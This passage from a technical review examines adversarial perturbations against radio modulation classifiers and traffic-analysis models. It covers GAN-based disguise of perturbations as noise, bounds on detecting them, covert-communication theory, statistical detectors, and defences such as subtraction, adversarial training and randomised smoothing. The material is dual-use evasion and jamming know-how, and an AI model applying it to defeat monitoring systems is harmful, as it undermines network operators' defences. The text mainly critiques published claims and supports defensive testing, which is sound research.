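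Whether a perturbation is distributed like noise does not depend on its power. A perturbation ten times as strong as the noise can still have Gaussian values, and a defender can easily find a fixed vector far below the noise by averaging pilot signals. Even a weak, perfectly Gaussian perturbation can be detected from the classifier's behaviour if it makes the outputs unusually uncertain or produces a label that contradicts another measurement of the signal.

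### The discriminator as a penalty

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples. The discriminator learns to tell these samples from real ones, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. Here the generator is the perturbation generator, and the real samples are natural noise.

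Bahramali and colleagues add a penalty term, $\alpha R(G(z))$, to the generator's objective. $R$ is high when the discriminator takes the perturbation for noise, and the weight $\alpha$ determines how much harm the generator gives up for a better disguise. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw samples of Gaussian noise, and run the generator on random triggers to get perturbations.
2. Train the discriminator to output 1 for perturbations and 0 for noise.
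3. Train the generator on the recorded signals, using the discriminator's output in the penalty.

The best possible discriminator depends only on the two probability densities. If $p_G$ is the density of the perturbations and $p_N$ that of the noise, its output for a vector $v$ is

$$D(v) = \frac{p_G(v)}{p_G(v) + p_N(v)}$$

Where noise is three times as likely as a perturbation to produce $v$, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.25. It outputs 0.5 everywhere only if the two distributions are identical. A real discriminator has limited size and training data, so it can also output values near 0.5 because it has failed to learn the difference.

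Bahramali and colleagues do not give a formula for $R$. $\ln(1 - D(G(z)))$ would work with their labels, but elsewhere they describe the discriminator's output as the probability that a sample is Gaussian, which reverses those labels. A tester who mixes the two conventions would train the generator to produce perturbations that look as unlike noise as possible.

For packet timing, Nasr and colleagues use the same procedure with a different target. Following earlier measurements of network jitter, they take natural jitter to have a Laplace distribution, whose density is

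$$p(t) = \frac{1}{2b}\, e^{-|t-\mu|/b}$$

The Laplace distribution with mean $\mu$ and scale $b$ has a sharp peak at $\mu$, longer tails than a Gaussian, and a standard deviation of $b\sqrt{2}$. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 ms, half the timing changes are smaller than 10 ms, but one in twenty is larger than 42 ms. No such penalty applies to packet sizes.

### What the disguise costs

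For radio, Bahramali and colleagues tested the penalty only on the autoencoder link, at a PSR of −6 dB. They measured the discriminator's success by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | F1 score of the discriminator | Harm to the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | greatest |
| 50 | 0.61 | slightly less |
| 500 | 0.53 | much less, but still considerable |

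They conclude that a perturbation can be very hard to detect while losing only a little of its effect, but no single row shows both. The loss is small at a score of 0.61, and the score comes close to 0.5 only where the loss is large.

For website fingerprinting, the preprint by Nasr and colleagues reports Var-CNN's error rates with and without the Laplace penalty. The rates without the penalty differ from those in the published version by up to two percentage points. The last column shows the share of added errors that remained under the penalty, after subtracting from both rates the 7% of traces that Var-CNN mislabels without any perturbation.

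| Standard deviation of timing changes | Error rate without penalty | Error rate with penalty | Share of added errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 37.7% | 22.7% | 51% |
| 10 ms | 68.1% | 38.7% | 52% |
| 20 ms | 96.6% | 91.5% | 94% |
| 30 ms | 94.3% | 90.4% | 96% |
| 50 ms | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99% |

The penalty halves the effect of small timing changes and makes almost no difference at 20 ms and above. At 20 ms, the disguised perturbation lowers accuracy from 93% to 8.5%, or by 84.5 points. Nasr and colleagues give the drop as 89.6%, which is the figure for the undisguised perturbation. The targeted results in the same table are identical to the last decimal place with and without the penalty, which suggests a copying error, so they can't be used to judge how much the disguise weakens a targeted perturbation.

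Nasr and colleagues did not test Var-CNN with random Laplace jitter, so their results don't establish that large perturbations are easy to disguise. If 20 ms of random jitter is enough to ruin the classifier, disguising the perturbation would barely weaken the attack because designing it added little to the effect of the jitter alone.

DeepCorr recognised 78% of true pairs under random jitter of 20 ms, 68% under the undisguised perturbation, and 71% under the disguised one. The disguised perturbation therefore kept 7 of the 10 percentage points by which the undisguised one had outperformed random jitter.

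### Why a perfect disguise would be useless

Neither natural noise nor a universal perturbation depends on the signal. So if a generator's perturbations had exactly the distribution of Gaussian noise, they would harm any classifier exactly as much as Gaussian jamming of the same power. Any extra harm comes from a difference between the two distributions, which a good enough detector can find.

The argument also gives a minimum for how well detection can work. Let $E_P$ be a classifier's error rate under the perturbations and $E_N$ its error rate under natural noise of equal power. A detector receives one sample, which is equally likely to be a perturbation or noise. It adds the sample to a recorded signal whose label it knows, runs the classifier, and answers "perturbation" if the label comes out wrong. Its accuracy is

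$$\tfrac{1}{2}E_P + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - E_N) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + E_P - E_N\big)$$

If a perturbation causes errors 40 percentage points more often than noise does, the best possible detector can tell the two apart with at least 70% accuracy from a single sample, regardless of how the perturbation was trained.

DeepCorr recognises 78% of true pairs under natural jitter and 71% under the disguised perturbations. This 7-point difference guarantees a detector only 53.5% accuracy from a single observation, but a detector can combine many. An observer who sends its own connections through the relay knows which pairs are true and can count how many DeepCorr recognises. About 400 connections are enough to tell the two rates apart with false positive and false negative rates of 5%. The observer would have to know how much natural jitter to expect, since more of it would also lower the recognition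 rate.

The autoencoder experiment does not compare the perturbations with Gaussian noise of equal power, but such noise at a PSR of −6 dB would by itself lower an SNR of 14 dB to 5.4 dB, which does considerable harm. The perturbations at $\alpha = 500$ have an advantage over Gaussian noise only if they do more harm than this, which would mean that they differ from it in some way the discriminator did not detect.

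### What the F1 score leaves out

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of perturbations caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Bahramali and colleagues treat 0.5 as the F1 score of random guessing, which is correct if half the samples are perturbations and the detector guesses each way equally often. On the same mix of samples, a detector that labels everything a perturbation has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.67. That is higher than the discriminator's score at either setting of the penalty, even though this detector's output doesn't depend on the sample.

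A useful detector can also have a low score. One that never raises a false alarm and catches 36% of perturbations has an F1 score of 0.53, but over ten perturbations it has about a 99% chance of catching at least one. The published scores are not enough to determine whether the discriminator was this kind of detector or was guessing.

The discriminator was also weak. It had one hidden layer of 50 units and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a tenth of the generator's. Its score comes from the same training in which the generator learned to fool it. A detector trained afterwards on the finished generator's output could do much better, because the generator was never trained against it.

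Bahramali and colleagues gave the Gaussian noise the same mean and standard deviation as the perturbations, so the discriminator could not tell them apart by overall power. It could use only differences in shape, and each perturbation had just 14 values. Its task was easier than an operator's in one respect, because it received the perturbation alone, without the signal or receiver noise.

In the published pseudocode, the discriminator receives the generator's raw output, before the remapping function applies the power cap. The cap may then scale every perturbation down to the same power, whereas the power of Gaussian noise varies between vectors, with a standard deviation of about 38% for vectors of 14 values and about 9% for vectors of 256. If so, a detector that compares the spread of powers might detect perturbations that passed as noise before the cap. A tester should apply the cap first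 and give the detector what the transmitter would send.

The evidence for network traffic is weaker. Nasr and colleagues used a larger discriminator, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, but they report no score for it. Their histogram of timing changes, with a standard deviation of 30 ms, follows the Laplace curve, but a histogram ignores order. Jitter values sorted from smallest to largest could have the same histogram and still be easy to tell from natural jitter.

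The histogram also shows the changes that the generator requested. A relay without a buffer cannot shorten many of the gaps, so the changes an observer could measure would have a different distribution. Even if the relay could make every change exactly, natural jitter would add to it. Unlike independent Gaussian variables, two independent Laplace variables do not add up to a variable of the same type. If both have the same spread, their sum has half the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of either one. An observer with enough packets could measure both this difference and the doubled variance.

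### How much a power measurement reveals

The matched-power test excluded the measurement that an operator would probably try first. Suppose the receiver's noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and the perturbing party has a perfect disguise, so that its perturbation is also Gaussian, with $r$ times the power of the noise. A received value $v$ then has variance $\sigma^2$ without the perturbation and $(1+r)\sigma^2$ with it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities measures the evidence that $v$ provides for a perturbation:

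$$\ln\frac{p_1(v)}{p_0(v)} = \frac{v^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{r}{1+r} - \frac{1}{2}\ln(1+r)$$

The received value enters only through its square, so the best detector simply measures power. When a perturbation is present, $v^2$ averages $(1+r)\sigma^2$, and the average evidence per value is

$$\frac{r - \ln(1+r)}{2} \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of evidence based on natural logarithms, and 2.3 nats multiply the odds by ten. Evidence from independent values adds up, so a window of 128 I/Q samples, with two values per sample, provides 256 times as much evidence as one value. The table also gives the share of perturbed windows that a power detector catches at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand unperturbed windows.

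| PNR | $r$ | Rise in noise power | Evidence per window | Perturbed windows caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1 | 3.0 dB | 39 nats | all but about 3 in a million |
| −5 dB | 0.32 | 1.2 dB | 5.3 nats | 56% |
| −10 dB | 0.1 | 0.4 dB | 0.6 nats | 3% |

A perturbation as strong as the noise, which much of the radio literature calls imperceptible, is thus obvious from a single window. At a PNR of −10 dB, one window reveals very little, but with 33 windows, which together last about 4 milliseconds at the radio data set's sample rate, the detector catches 99.9% of perturbations at the same false-alarm rate.

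In the autoencoder experiment, the PSR was −6 dB and the SNR ranged from 0 to 14 dB, so the PNR ranged from −6 to 8 dB. For a message of 14 values, the evidence of a perturbation rises from 0.2 nats at the lowest SNR to 30 nats at the highest. The F1 scores are averaged over SNR levels, so they don't show this difference.

These figures are a minimum because, among all perturbations of a given average power, one with independent Gaussian values provides the least evidence. A fixed vector that the operator already knows provides $nr/2$ nats over $n$ values, or 12.8 nats per window at a PNR of −10 dB. If the perturbations vary but all lie in 10 known directions out of 256, they provide 6.5 nats. The GAN penalty can therefore make detection harder by reducing the evidence towards 0.6 nats, but it cannot reduce the evidence further without lowering the perturbation's power.

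All of this depends on knowing $\sigma^2$. If the operator knows the usual noise level only to within half a decibel, they cannot attribute a rise of 0.4 dB to a perturbation, no matter how many windows they measure. The noise level drifts as receivers warm up and interference changes, so an operator should measure this drift before relying on the table.

The calculation also applies to noise alone, or to what remains after the operator subtracts a known pilot. When an unknown signal is present at an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise raises the total power by only 0.4 dB, which ordinary fading can easily hide. The detector must also measure power before any rescaling. The windows in RML2016.10a have been normalised, which removes most of the information about power.

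### The link to covert communication

The same calculation underlies the theory of covert communication, in which a transmitter tries to send a message without a listener noticing the transmission. For small $r$, the evidence over $n$ values is about $nr^2/4$. To keep it constant as $n$ grows, the transmitter has to reduce $r$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If 256 values are safe at a PNR of −10 dB, then 25,600 values are equally safe only at −20 dB.

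*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) derives the resulting limit, the square-root law. Over $n$ uses of a Gaussian channel, a transmitter that knows a lower bound on the listener's noise can send on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits while keeping the sum of the listener's false-alarm and miss probabilities close to 1. If it tries to send more, then as $n$ grows either the listener detects it almost surely or the intended receiver cannot decode the message. *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels* (2023) limits the listener's evidence using Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of measure as the one given in nats above.

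Perturbations are harder to hide than covert transmissions. A covert transmitter can lower its power by spreading its message over a longer time, but a perturbation needs a certain power in each window to change that window's label, however long the perturbing continues. If the operator knows the noise level, it can therefore eventually detect perturbations added to every window. The perturbing party can delay detection by perturbing only a few windows, at times the operator cannot predict, but it then affects only those windows.

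A listener's uncertainty about the noise also helps the perturbing party. *Challenges in Covert Wireless Communications with Active Warden on AWGN channels* (2019) describes work on listeners who measure power but are unsure of their noise variance. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which the listener has extra information.

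*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) extends the square-root law from Gaussian noise to more general kinds. The law does not simply carry over to packet timing, however. According to the overview *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a sender can communicate covertly at a constant rate through the timing of packets in a queue if it shares a long enough secret key with the receiver. The power table is therefore of little use for estimating how well an observer could detect delays added by a relay.

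### Two other GAN designs

Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, trained a generator against two discriminators at once. CDI stands for channel distribution information, which means the attacker knows how the channel behaves on average but not its state at any moment. During training, each perturbation passes through a randomly drawn channel with fading, shadowing and path loss. One discriminator compares the result with Gaussian noise. The other compares it with perturbations that the fast gradient method computes for known signals and an ideal channel, so the generator learns to make perturbations that still resemble gradient perturbations when they reach the receiver.

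On VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB, the generator needed about 3 dB less received power than earlier channel-aware methods to reduce accuracy by the same amount. The evidence that its perturbations are hard to tell from natural noise is weaker, because the F1 score of 0.5 for each of the two discriminators was a training goal, not the result of a detection test. Training used a weight of 1 for the noise penalty and 50 for the gradient penalty.

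The two goals also conflict. The received perturbations cannot match the distributions of both Gaussian noise and gradient perturbations, because those distributions differ. Gradients for different signals share a few directions, which is why the earlier universal methods work, while white noise has no preferred direction. At least one discriminator must therefore have failed to detect a real difference, possibly in part because the discriminators' learning rate was a thousandth of the generator's.

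*Multi-Objective GAN-Based Adversarial Attack Technique for Modulation Classifiers* (Freitas de Araujo-Filho, Kaddoum and colleagues, 2022) has the discriminator compare clean and perturbed signals instead of noise and perturbations. It uses a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator estimates how far, on average, samples of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Adding an independent perturbation to a signal always changes the signal's distribution unless the perturbation is zero. This penalty therefore favours weak perturbations, whereas the Gaussian penalty with matched variance favours a certain shape regardless of power.

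Their training also adjusts the balance between disguise and harm automatically. The generator minimises

$$-\frac{D(x+G(z))}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+G(z)),\, y\big)}{2\sigma_2^2} + \ln(\sigma_1\sigma_2)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the classifier gives the correct label $y$, and training adjusts $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ along with the generator. For a positive loss $L$, the best choice is $\sigma^2 = L$, so a large loss gets a small weight and neither dominates.

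As printed, the formula would train the generator to help the classifier, because minimising the cross-entropy makes the correct label more likely. Reversing the sign would make the term negative, and training could then lower the total without limit by shrinking $\sigma_2$ towards zero. The discriminator's term can cause the same failure, because a Wasserstein discriminator can output any number. A tester who reimplements the method needs losses that stay positive, such as the cross-entropy to a chosen wrong label. The method is also supposed to need only the classifier's final label, which provides no gradient, and Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues do not explain how they trained through it.

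They report that perturbations at a PNR of 0 dB lowered the accuracy of VT-CNN2 by 37% at an SNR of 10 dB, 56% at 0 dB and 7% at −10 dB. They count perturbations below a PNR of 0 dB as imperceptible. But at that limit the perturbation is as strong as the signal when the SNR is 0 dB, and ten times as strong when it is −10 dB. Jamming of equal power would do much of the damage at those two SNRs. They compare jamming with the designed perturbation only at an SNR of 10 dB, where the perturbation did more harm.

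Their scenario also differs from jamming because malicious software inside the receiver adds the perturbation after the signal has been digitized. The perturbation therefore doesn't pass through a wireless channel, and measuring power at the antenna would not reveal it. The operator could instead compare the samples before and after the point where the software sits.

As further evidence of concealment, they plot a waveform before and after the perturbation and find the two hard to tell apart by eye. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) argues that visible changes in a waveform cannot accurately measure concealment, and proposes a metric based on how signal processing quantifies noise. It also considers that an eavesdropper's filter can remove part of a perturbation.

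### Detectors that use the signal and the classifier

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller developed two statistical tests that do not need to isolate the perturbation. The first uses the peak-to-average power ratio, which is the highest power in a window divided by the mean power. If four samples have powers of 1, 2, 1 and 4, the ratio is 4 / 2 = 2. Doubling every power leaves it at 2, so the test works without knowing how much the channel has weakened the signal. (This holds when the signal arrives by a single path. Overlapping reflections can change the ratio.)

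Each modulation scheme has a characteristic distribution of this ratio. The operator collects windows that the classifier has given the same label and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare their ratios with those of genuine signals of that type. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.

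The experiment used windows of 1,024 I/Q samples, or about 100 symbols, from four modulation schemes at high SNR. The classifier was almost always right on clean signals. Perturbations computed for each input with a variant of the fast gradient method lowered its accuracy by 30 to 40%. The table gives p-values from one of the comparisons by number of windows.

| Modulation | 50 perturbed windows | 50 genuine windows | 200 perturbed windows |
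|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.0044 | $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 0.36 | $2.0 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.001, 50 windows are enough to reveal the perturbation for every modulation scheme except 16QAM. Even 200 windows are not enough for 16QAM, because its amplitude varies so much that 1,024 samples give a poor estimate of the ratio.

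For genuine signals, every p-value between 0 and 1 is about equally likely, however large the two sets being compared are. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller misread the p-value as the confidence that the sets share a distribution, and so expect it to approach 1 for genuine signals as the sets grow. Values of 0.24 and 0.36 are no cause for concern, but 0.0044 for genuine BPSK would be a false alarm at the common threshold of 0.01. One run per scheme is not enough to estimate how often such false alarms occur.

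This test looks for a contradiction between the label and the signal, so it can work however noise-like the perturbation is. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020), a survey of machine learning for radio, notes that the test is specific to modulation classification but does not depend on the model. But ordinary mistakes create the same contradiction. VT-CNN2 mislabels about 31% of clean signals at an SNR of 10 dB, so an operator would have to compare the ratios with those of all clean windows given the same label, including the mislabelled ones.

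The second test uses the classifier's softmax output, the probabilities it assigns to the classes. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compute the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and higher when it is spread across classes. The classifier gave nearly all the probability to one class for genuine signals but spread it widely for perturbed ones. For BPSK, 50 windows gave a p-value of about $10^{-22}$, far lower than the power ratio gave. The difference appeared only after full training, because after two passes through the training data the outputs for genuine signals were spread out too.

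A GAN penalty on the perturbation's distribution does not remove this trace. But noise also makes a classifier less certain, so the operator needs reference outputs from the same SNR. The 2020 review *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* adds that the test's effectiveness depends on the waveform and the channel. An attacker who knows about the test could also train the generator to cause confident mistakes. The 2019 experiments did not include such a generator or any universal perturbation.

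Newer work builds detection into the classifier. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds an extra token to a transformer that classifies modulation. The token's output indicates whether the signal is adversarial, and if it is, the operator treats the label as unreliable. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* withholds the label when it rejects an input. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) proposes cleaning the signal instead.

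### Testing a claim of undetectability

A reliable test of whether perturbations can be told from natural noise starts after the generator has been trained. The tester freezes the generator, produces new perturbations, applies the power cap, a random phase and the channel, and adds receiver noise. For traffic, the tester passes recorded connections with the perturbation through a queue and measures the resulting delays. The comparison set should contain natural noise or jitter as the operator would record it, without matching its power to that of the perturbations. A second run with matched power then measures how well the perturbations can be distinguished by shape alone.

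The tester should train several detectors from scratch to separate the two sets, then test each on unseen data. The detectors should include neural networks larger than the published discriminators, a power measurement, and a test for correlation between samples. To test for correlation, the tester computes the covariance matrix of the received vectors. White noise gives roughly equal eigenvalues, while perturbations concentrated in a few directions give a few large ones. If the receiver filters its input, natural noise is correlated too, so the tester needs to compare the matrix with that of recorded noise.

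The tester should also add each successful detector to the generator's training penalty and retrain the generator. The tester must then train a new detector against the retrained generator, because relying on the old detector's failure would repeat the mistake in the published F1 scores. Each round should report the harm to the classifier alongside the harm from equal-power noise, since a generator can always avoid detection by producing ordinary noise.

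Researchers should report the share of perturbations caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, for single windows and for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 windows. A receiver that continuously classifies 128-microsecond windows handles about 7,800 of them every second. At one false alarm per thousand windows, it would raise about eight false alarms a second, so an operator has to either combine windows or set a much stricter threshold.

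## How radio classifiers are defended

An operator who expects universal perturbations can subtract them from the received signal, train the classifier on perturbed examples, take a vote over noisy copies of each signal, or withhold the label when an input looks unfamiliar. A statistical detector alone only raises an alarm and does not change the classifier. How well these defences work depends on whether the attacker adapts to them. If a perturbation is computed on the undefended classifier and then tested on the defended one, the results apply only to an attacker who has not noticed the change.

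The tester should therefore recompute the perturbation against the complete defended system, including any denoiser, detector or rejection threshold. If the defence makes random choices, the tester averages the gradient over them. If one of its steps has no useful gradient, the tester replaces that step with a smooth approximation while computing the perturbation. The tester should also run the old perturbation, because if it does more harm than the new one, the search for the new one has failed. Of the tests described below, only the one on the neural rejection system clearly follows this procedure. If a test does not follow it, the measured accuracy is an upper limit on what the operator can expect against an opponent who adapts.

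### Subtracting the perturbation

Bahramali and colleagues tested subtraction at three levels of knowledge. At each level, the operator knows the power cap.

- An ad hoc operator knows nothing about the generator. It averages what remains of the received pilots after subtracting their known samples, and subtracts this average from later signals.
- A structure-aware operator knows the generator's architecture and has the same training data, but not the learned weights. It trains its own generator and subtracts one of that generator's outputs.
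- A model-aware operator also knows the weights. Bahramali and colleagues consider this impractical and include it for comparison.

Subtracting the estimated perturbation restores almost all of the lost accuracy when the attacker uses a single vector. Bahramali and colleagues averaged 10,000 pilots, which lowers the noise in the estimate by 40 dB, and VT-CNN2 then reached an accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.69 without a perturbation. Against the generator, subtraction lowered the structure-aware operator's accuracy to 0.23, from above 0.4 without any defence.

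To see why, let $\delta$ be the perturbation in the received signal and $\delta'$ the one the operator subtracts. Both have mean zero and average power $P$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If the operator subtracts $c\,\delta'$, the average power that remains is

$$P\,(1 - 2c\rho + c^2)$$

Two separately trained generators with different triggers produce nearly unrelated vectors, and a random phase alone would bring $\rho$ to zero. Subtracting the whole vector ($c = 1$) then doubles the perturbation's power to $2P$. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of −10 dB, this raises the perturbation from the noise level to 3 dB above it. Full subtraction reduces the power only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.5. The best value of $c$ is $\rho$, so an operator with an unrelated estimate should subtract nothing.

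The remainder is also more harmful than ordinary noise of the same power. The operator's generator was trained to fool the same classifier, and when the phase is random, $-\delta'$ does as much harm as $\delta'$, so subtracting $\delta'$ in effect adds a second designed perturbation to the first.

Bahramali and colleagues report that the model-aware operator removes the attack's effect completely, but the same calculation casts doubt on this result. Knowing the weights is not enough, because a different trigger or phase would again give an unrelated vector. Either the operator in this test also knew the trigger and the phase, or the generator's outputs were nearly identical. The paper does not specify which.

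An ad hoc operator does not run this risk, because averaging over many pilots leaves only what the perturbations have in common. Subtracting this common part, $m$, lowers the perturbations' average power from $P$ to $P - \|m\|^2$. The subtraction stopped helping once the generator was trained with the term that pushes successive perturbations apart.

Averaging also fails against a single vector if its phase varies from pilot to pilot, because rotations by random angles average to zero. Bahramali and colleagues include a random phase in their model but do not state whether it stays fixed across the 10,000 pilots. Subtraction worked, which implies that the phase was fixed and that the signals classified afterwards had the same phase. This is a strong assumption. At the radio data set's sample rate, 10,000 windows last 1.28 seconds. If the perturbing party's oscillator is off by one part in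 a million at a carrier frequency of 2.4 GHz, the phase turns through about 3,000 full circles in that time. Even if the operator knows the vector exactly, subtracting it with a phase error of $\varphi$ leaves a perturbation with $4\sin^2(\varphi/2)$ times the original power, which is 3% at 10 degrees, 100% at 60 degrees and 400% at 180 degrees.

Projection would remove the perturbation without requiring its phase, though Bahramali and colleagues did not test it. The operator writes what remains of each pilot as a vector of 128 complex numbers and computes the covariance matrix of these vectors. The matrix's top eigenvector gives the perturbation's direction regardless of phase. The operator then removes the component of every received signal along this direction, which also removes 1/128 of the signal's power if that power is evenly spread. For a generator whose outputs lie in ten such directions,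 the loss is about 8%. The attacker can spread its perturbations over more directions, but it then has to use less harmful ones.

Pilots raise a more basic problem for modulation classification, which *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as recognising a modulation scheme without the transmitter's cooperation. A transmitter that sends the operator pilots is cooperating, and could announce its scheme instead. An operator who monitors uncooperative transmitters would need its own test transmitter. Subtraction suits the autoencoder link and the OFDM receiver better, because their transmitter and receiver belong to one system.

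### Training on perturbed signals

Adversarial training replaces the usual loss with a weighted sum over clean and perturbed versions of each signal:

$$\gamma\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\gamma)\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The label $y$ is the correct one in both terms, so the network learns to ignore $\delta$. In the test by Bahramali and colleagues, the operator is structure-aware and adds perturbations from its own generator to the training signals. Against a single vector, it uses the estimate from the pilots. (The published pseudocode adds the perturbed signals only after the last epoch of training, so a network trained exactly as printed would never see them.)

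Despite this training, the generator raised the share of wrongly decoded messages on the autoencoder link by four orders of magnitude at a PSR of −6 dB, while the single vector had no effect. In the OFDM receiver, the generator increased bit errors ninefold, and the single vector had a negligible effect. The paper shows the result for the modulation classifier only as a curve.

Bahramali and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of perturbations, arguing that a network can learn one vector but not an extremely large set of them. This is plausible, but the two operators also had different information about the attack. One trained on an accurate estimate of the vector it would face, while the other trained on the outputs of a different generator from the attacker's. The paper also does not describe recomputing either perturbation on the retrained network. A new vector computed on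 that network might do far more harm than the old one, which the network had learned to ignore.

*Wireless Universal Adversarial Attack and Defense for Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2024) tests adversarial training under conditions that are harder for the attacker, who does not know the classifier and must send the perturbation through a wireless channel. A conditional GAN generates additional examples of channel behaviour for computing the perturbation, whereas the GANs in the previous section imitate noise. At a PNR of 0 dB, the perturbation lowered accuracy by 19.3%, and training on universal perturbations raised it by 11.2%. If both figures are percentage points, training recovered 58% of the loss and left a gap of about 8 points.

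The main weakness of adversarial training is that the perturbations used in training have to resemble those the classifier will meet. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, measured this with the input-specific fast gradient sign method, which moves every input value up or down by the same amount $\varepsilon$. They retrained VT-CNN2 on perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and tested it at an SNR of 16 dB. Retraining helped against perturbations with $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 or more but could lower accuracy when $\varepsilon$ was much smaller than in training. Signal amplitudes in this data set are around 0.01, so $\varepsilon = 0.001$ corresponds to a PSR of very roughly −17 dB and $\varepsilon = 0.005$ to about −3 dB.

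Zhang and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier for each of several perturbation strengths and add a network that estimates the strength and picks the classifier. The estimate was exactly right 72% of the time and within one level about 97% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the original VT-CNN2 was only about 10% accurate, while the new system reached about 60%. On clean signals, the new system was about 76% accurate at high SNR, which is lower than the original network, and the gap was widest at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB. The estimator probably causes part of this drop, because it recognised only 69% of clean signals as clean and sent the rest to classifiers trained for perturbed ones.

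Accuracy also depended on the type of perturbation used in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the system on fast-gradient perturbations and tested it on DeepFool, an iterative method that looks for the nearest class boundary, it gained only 8% over the original network at SNRs above 0 dB. Training on DeepFool itself brought accuracy to 57% at high SNR. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* also states that most adversarial training generalises poorly to types of attack not used in training.

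Zhang and colleagues claim gains of up to 50% even against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the defender. In their set-up, however, the attacker copies the network before the operator retrains it, so the attacker's knowledge is out of date.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two alternatives to their own system. A denoising autoencoder, which tries to reconstruct the clean signal before classification, restored accuracy to 50% at high SNR for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, but accuracy fell to nearly 10% as the perturbation grew stronger. The second alternative was an ensemble that averages the outputs of six networks, three that take I/Q samples as input and three that take their frequency spectra. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and high SNR, it was nearly 50% accurate, compared with over 60% for their own system, though the ensemble did better at SNRs between −10 and 5 dB. The ensemble had performed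 better in earlier work with only four modulation schemes. This study used all 11, including two types of amplitude modulation that the spectrum-based networks may handle poorly. Tests on a few easily separated schemes may therefore overstate how well a defence works.

### Voting over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the operator trains the classifier on signals with added Gaussian noise. To classify a new signal, the system makes $k$ copies, adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and picks the label that the classifier gives most often. If a statistical test cannot confirm this choice at the chosen confidence level, the system gives no label.

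Bahramali and colleagues tested this on the modulation classifier with their generator and a confidence level of 95%. They report accuracy only for the signals that received a label. Multiplying it by the share of signals labelled gives the share of all signals that the system labelled correctly:

| Copies $k$ | Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy on labelled signals | Share labelled | Correct, of all signals | Wrong, of all signals |
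|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 25.76% | 25.76% | unclear | unclear |
| 20 | 0.01 | 16.04% | 53.15% | 8.5% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 87.97% | 29.84% | 26.3% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 81.91% | 47.12% | 38.6% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 87.68% | 32.39% | 28.4% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 89.99% | 49.76% | 44.8% | 5.0% |

The first row has the same number for accuracy and for the share labelled. One of the two is probably a copying error, so the row is unusable.

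In the best setting, the system labels about 45% of all signals correctly. The undefended classifier may do about as well under the generator, so smoothing may add few correct labels, but it reduces wrong labels to 5% of all signals. The system could be useful to an operator who can wait for another window, but Bahramali and colleagues rightly consider it unacceptable for a communication link that has to decode every message. A tester should compare smoothing with a simpler rule that withholds the label whenever the ordinary classifier's highest output is low, to judge whether the noise helps.

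The standard version of the test explains why more copies increase the share labelled. When two labels compete, the winner needs at least 9 votes from 10 copies, but only 15 from 20. The low shares at $\sigma = 0.0001$ are harder to explain. Noise that weak is about a hundredth of the signal's amplitude and should almost never change a label, so nearly every vote should be unanimous. Either the network's output was random, for example because dropout was still active, or the test was not the standard one.

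Smoothing is attractive mainly for its guarantee. If the winning label has probability at least $p$ under the added noise, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the result, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and $p = 0.99$, this length is 0.0023. A signal window in the data set is roughly 0.1 long, so a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB is about 0.03 long, or about 13 times the guaranteed length. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.01 would nearly close this gap, but accuracy collapses at that noise level. Zhang and colleagues add that such guarantees are of limited use in radio because it is hard to set a meaningful bound on the attacker's perturbation.

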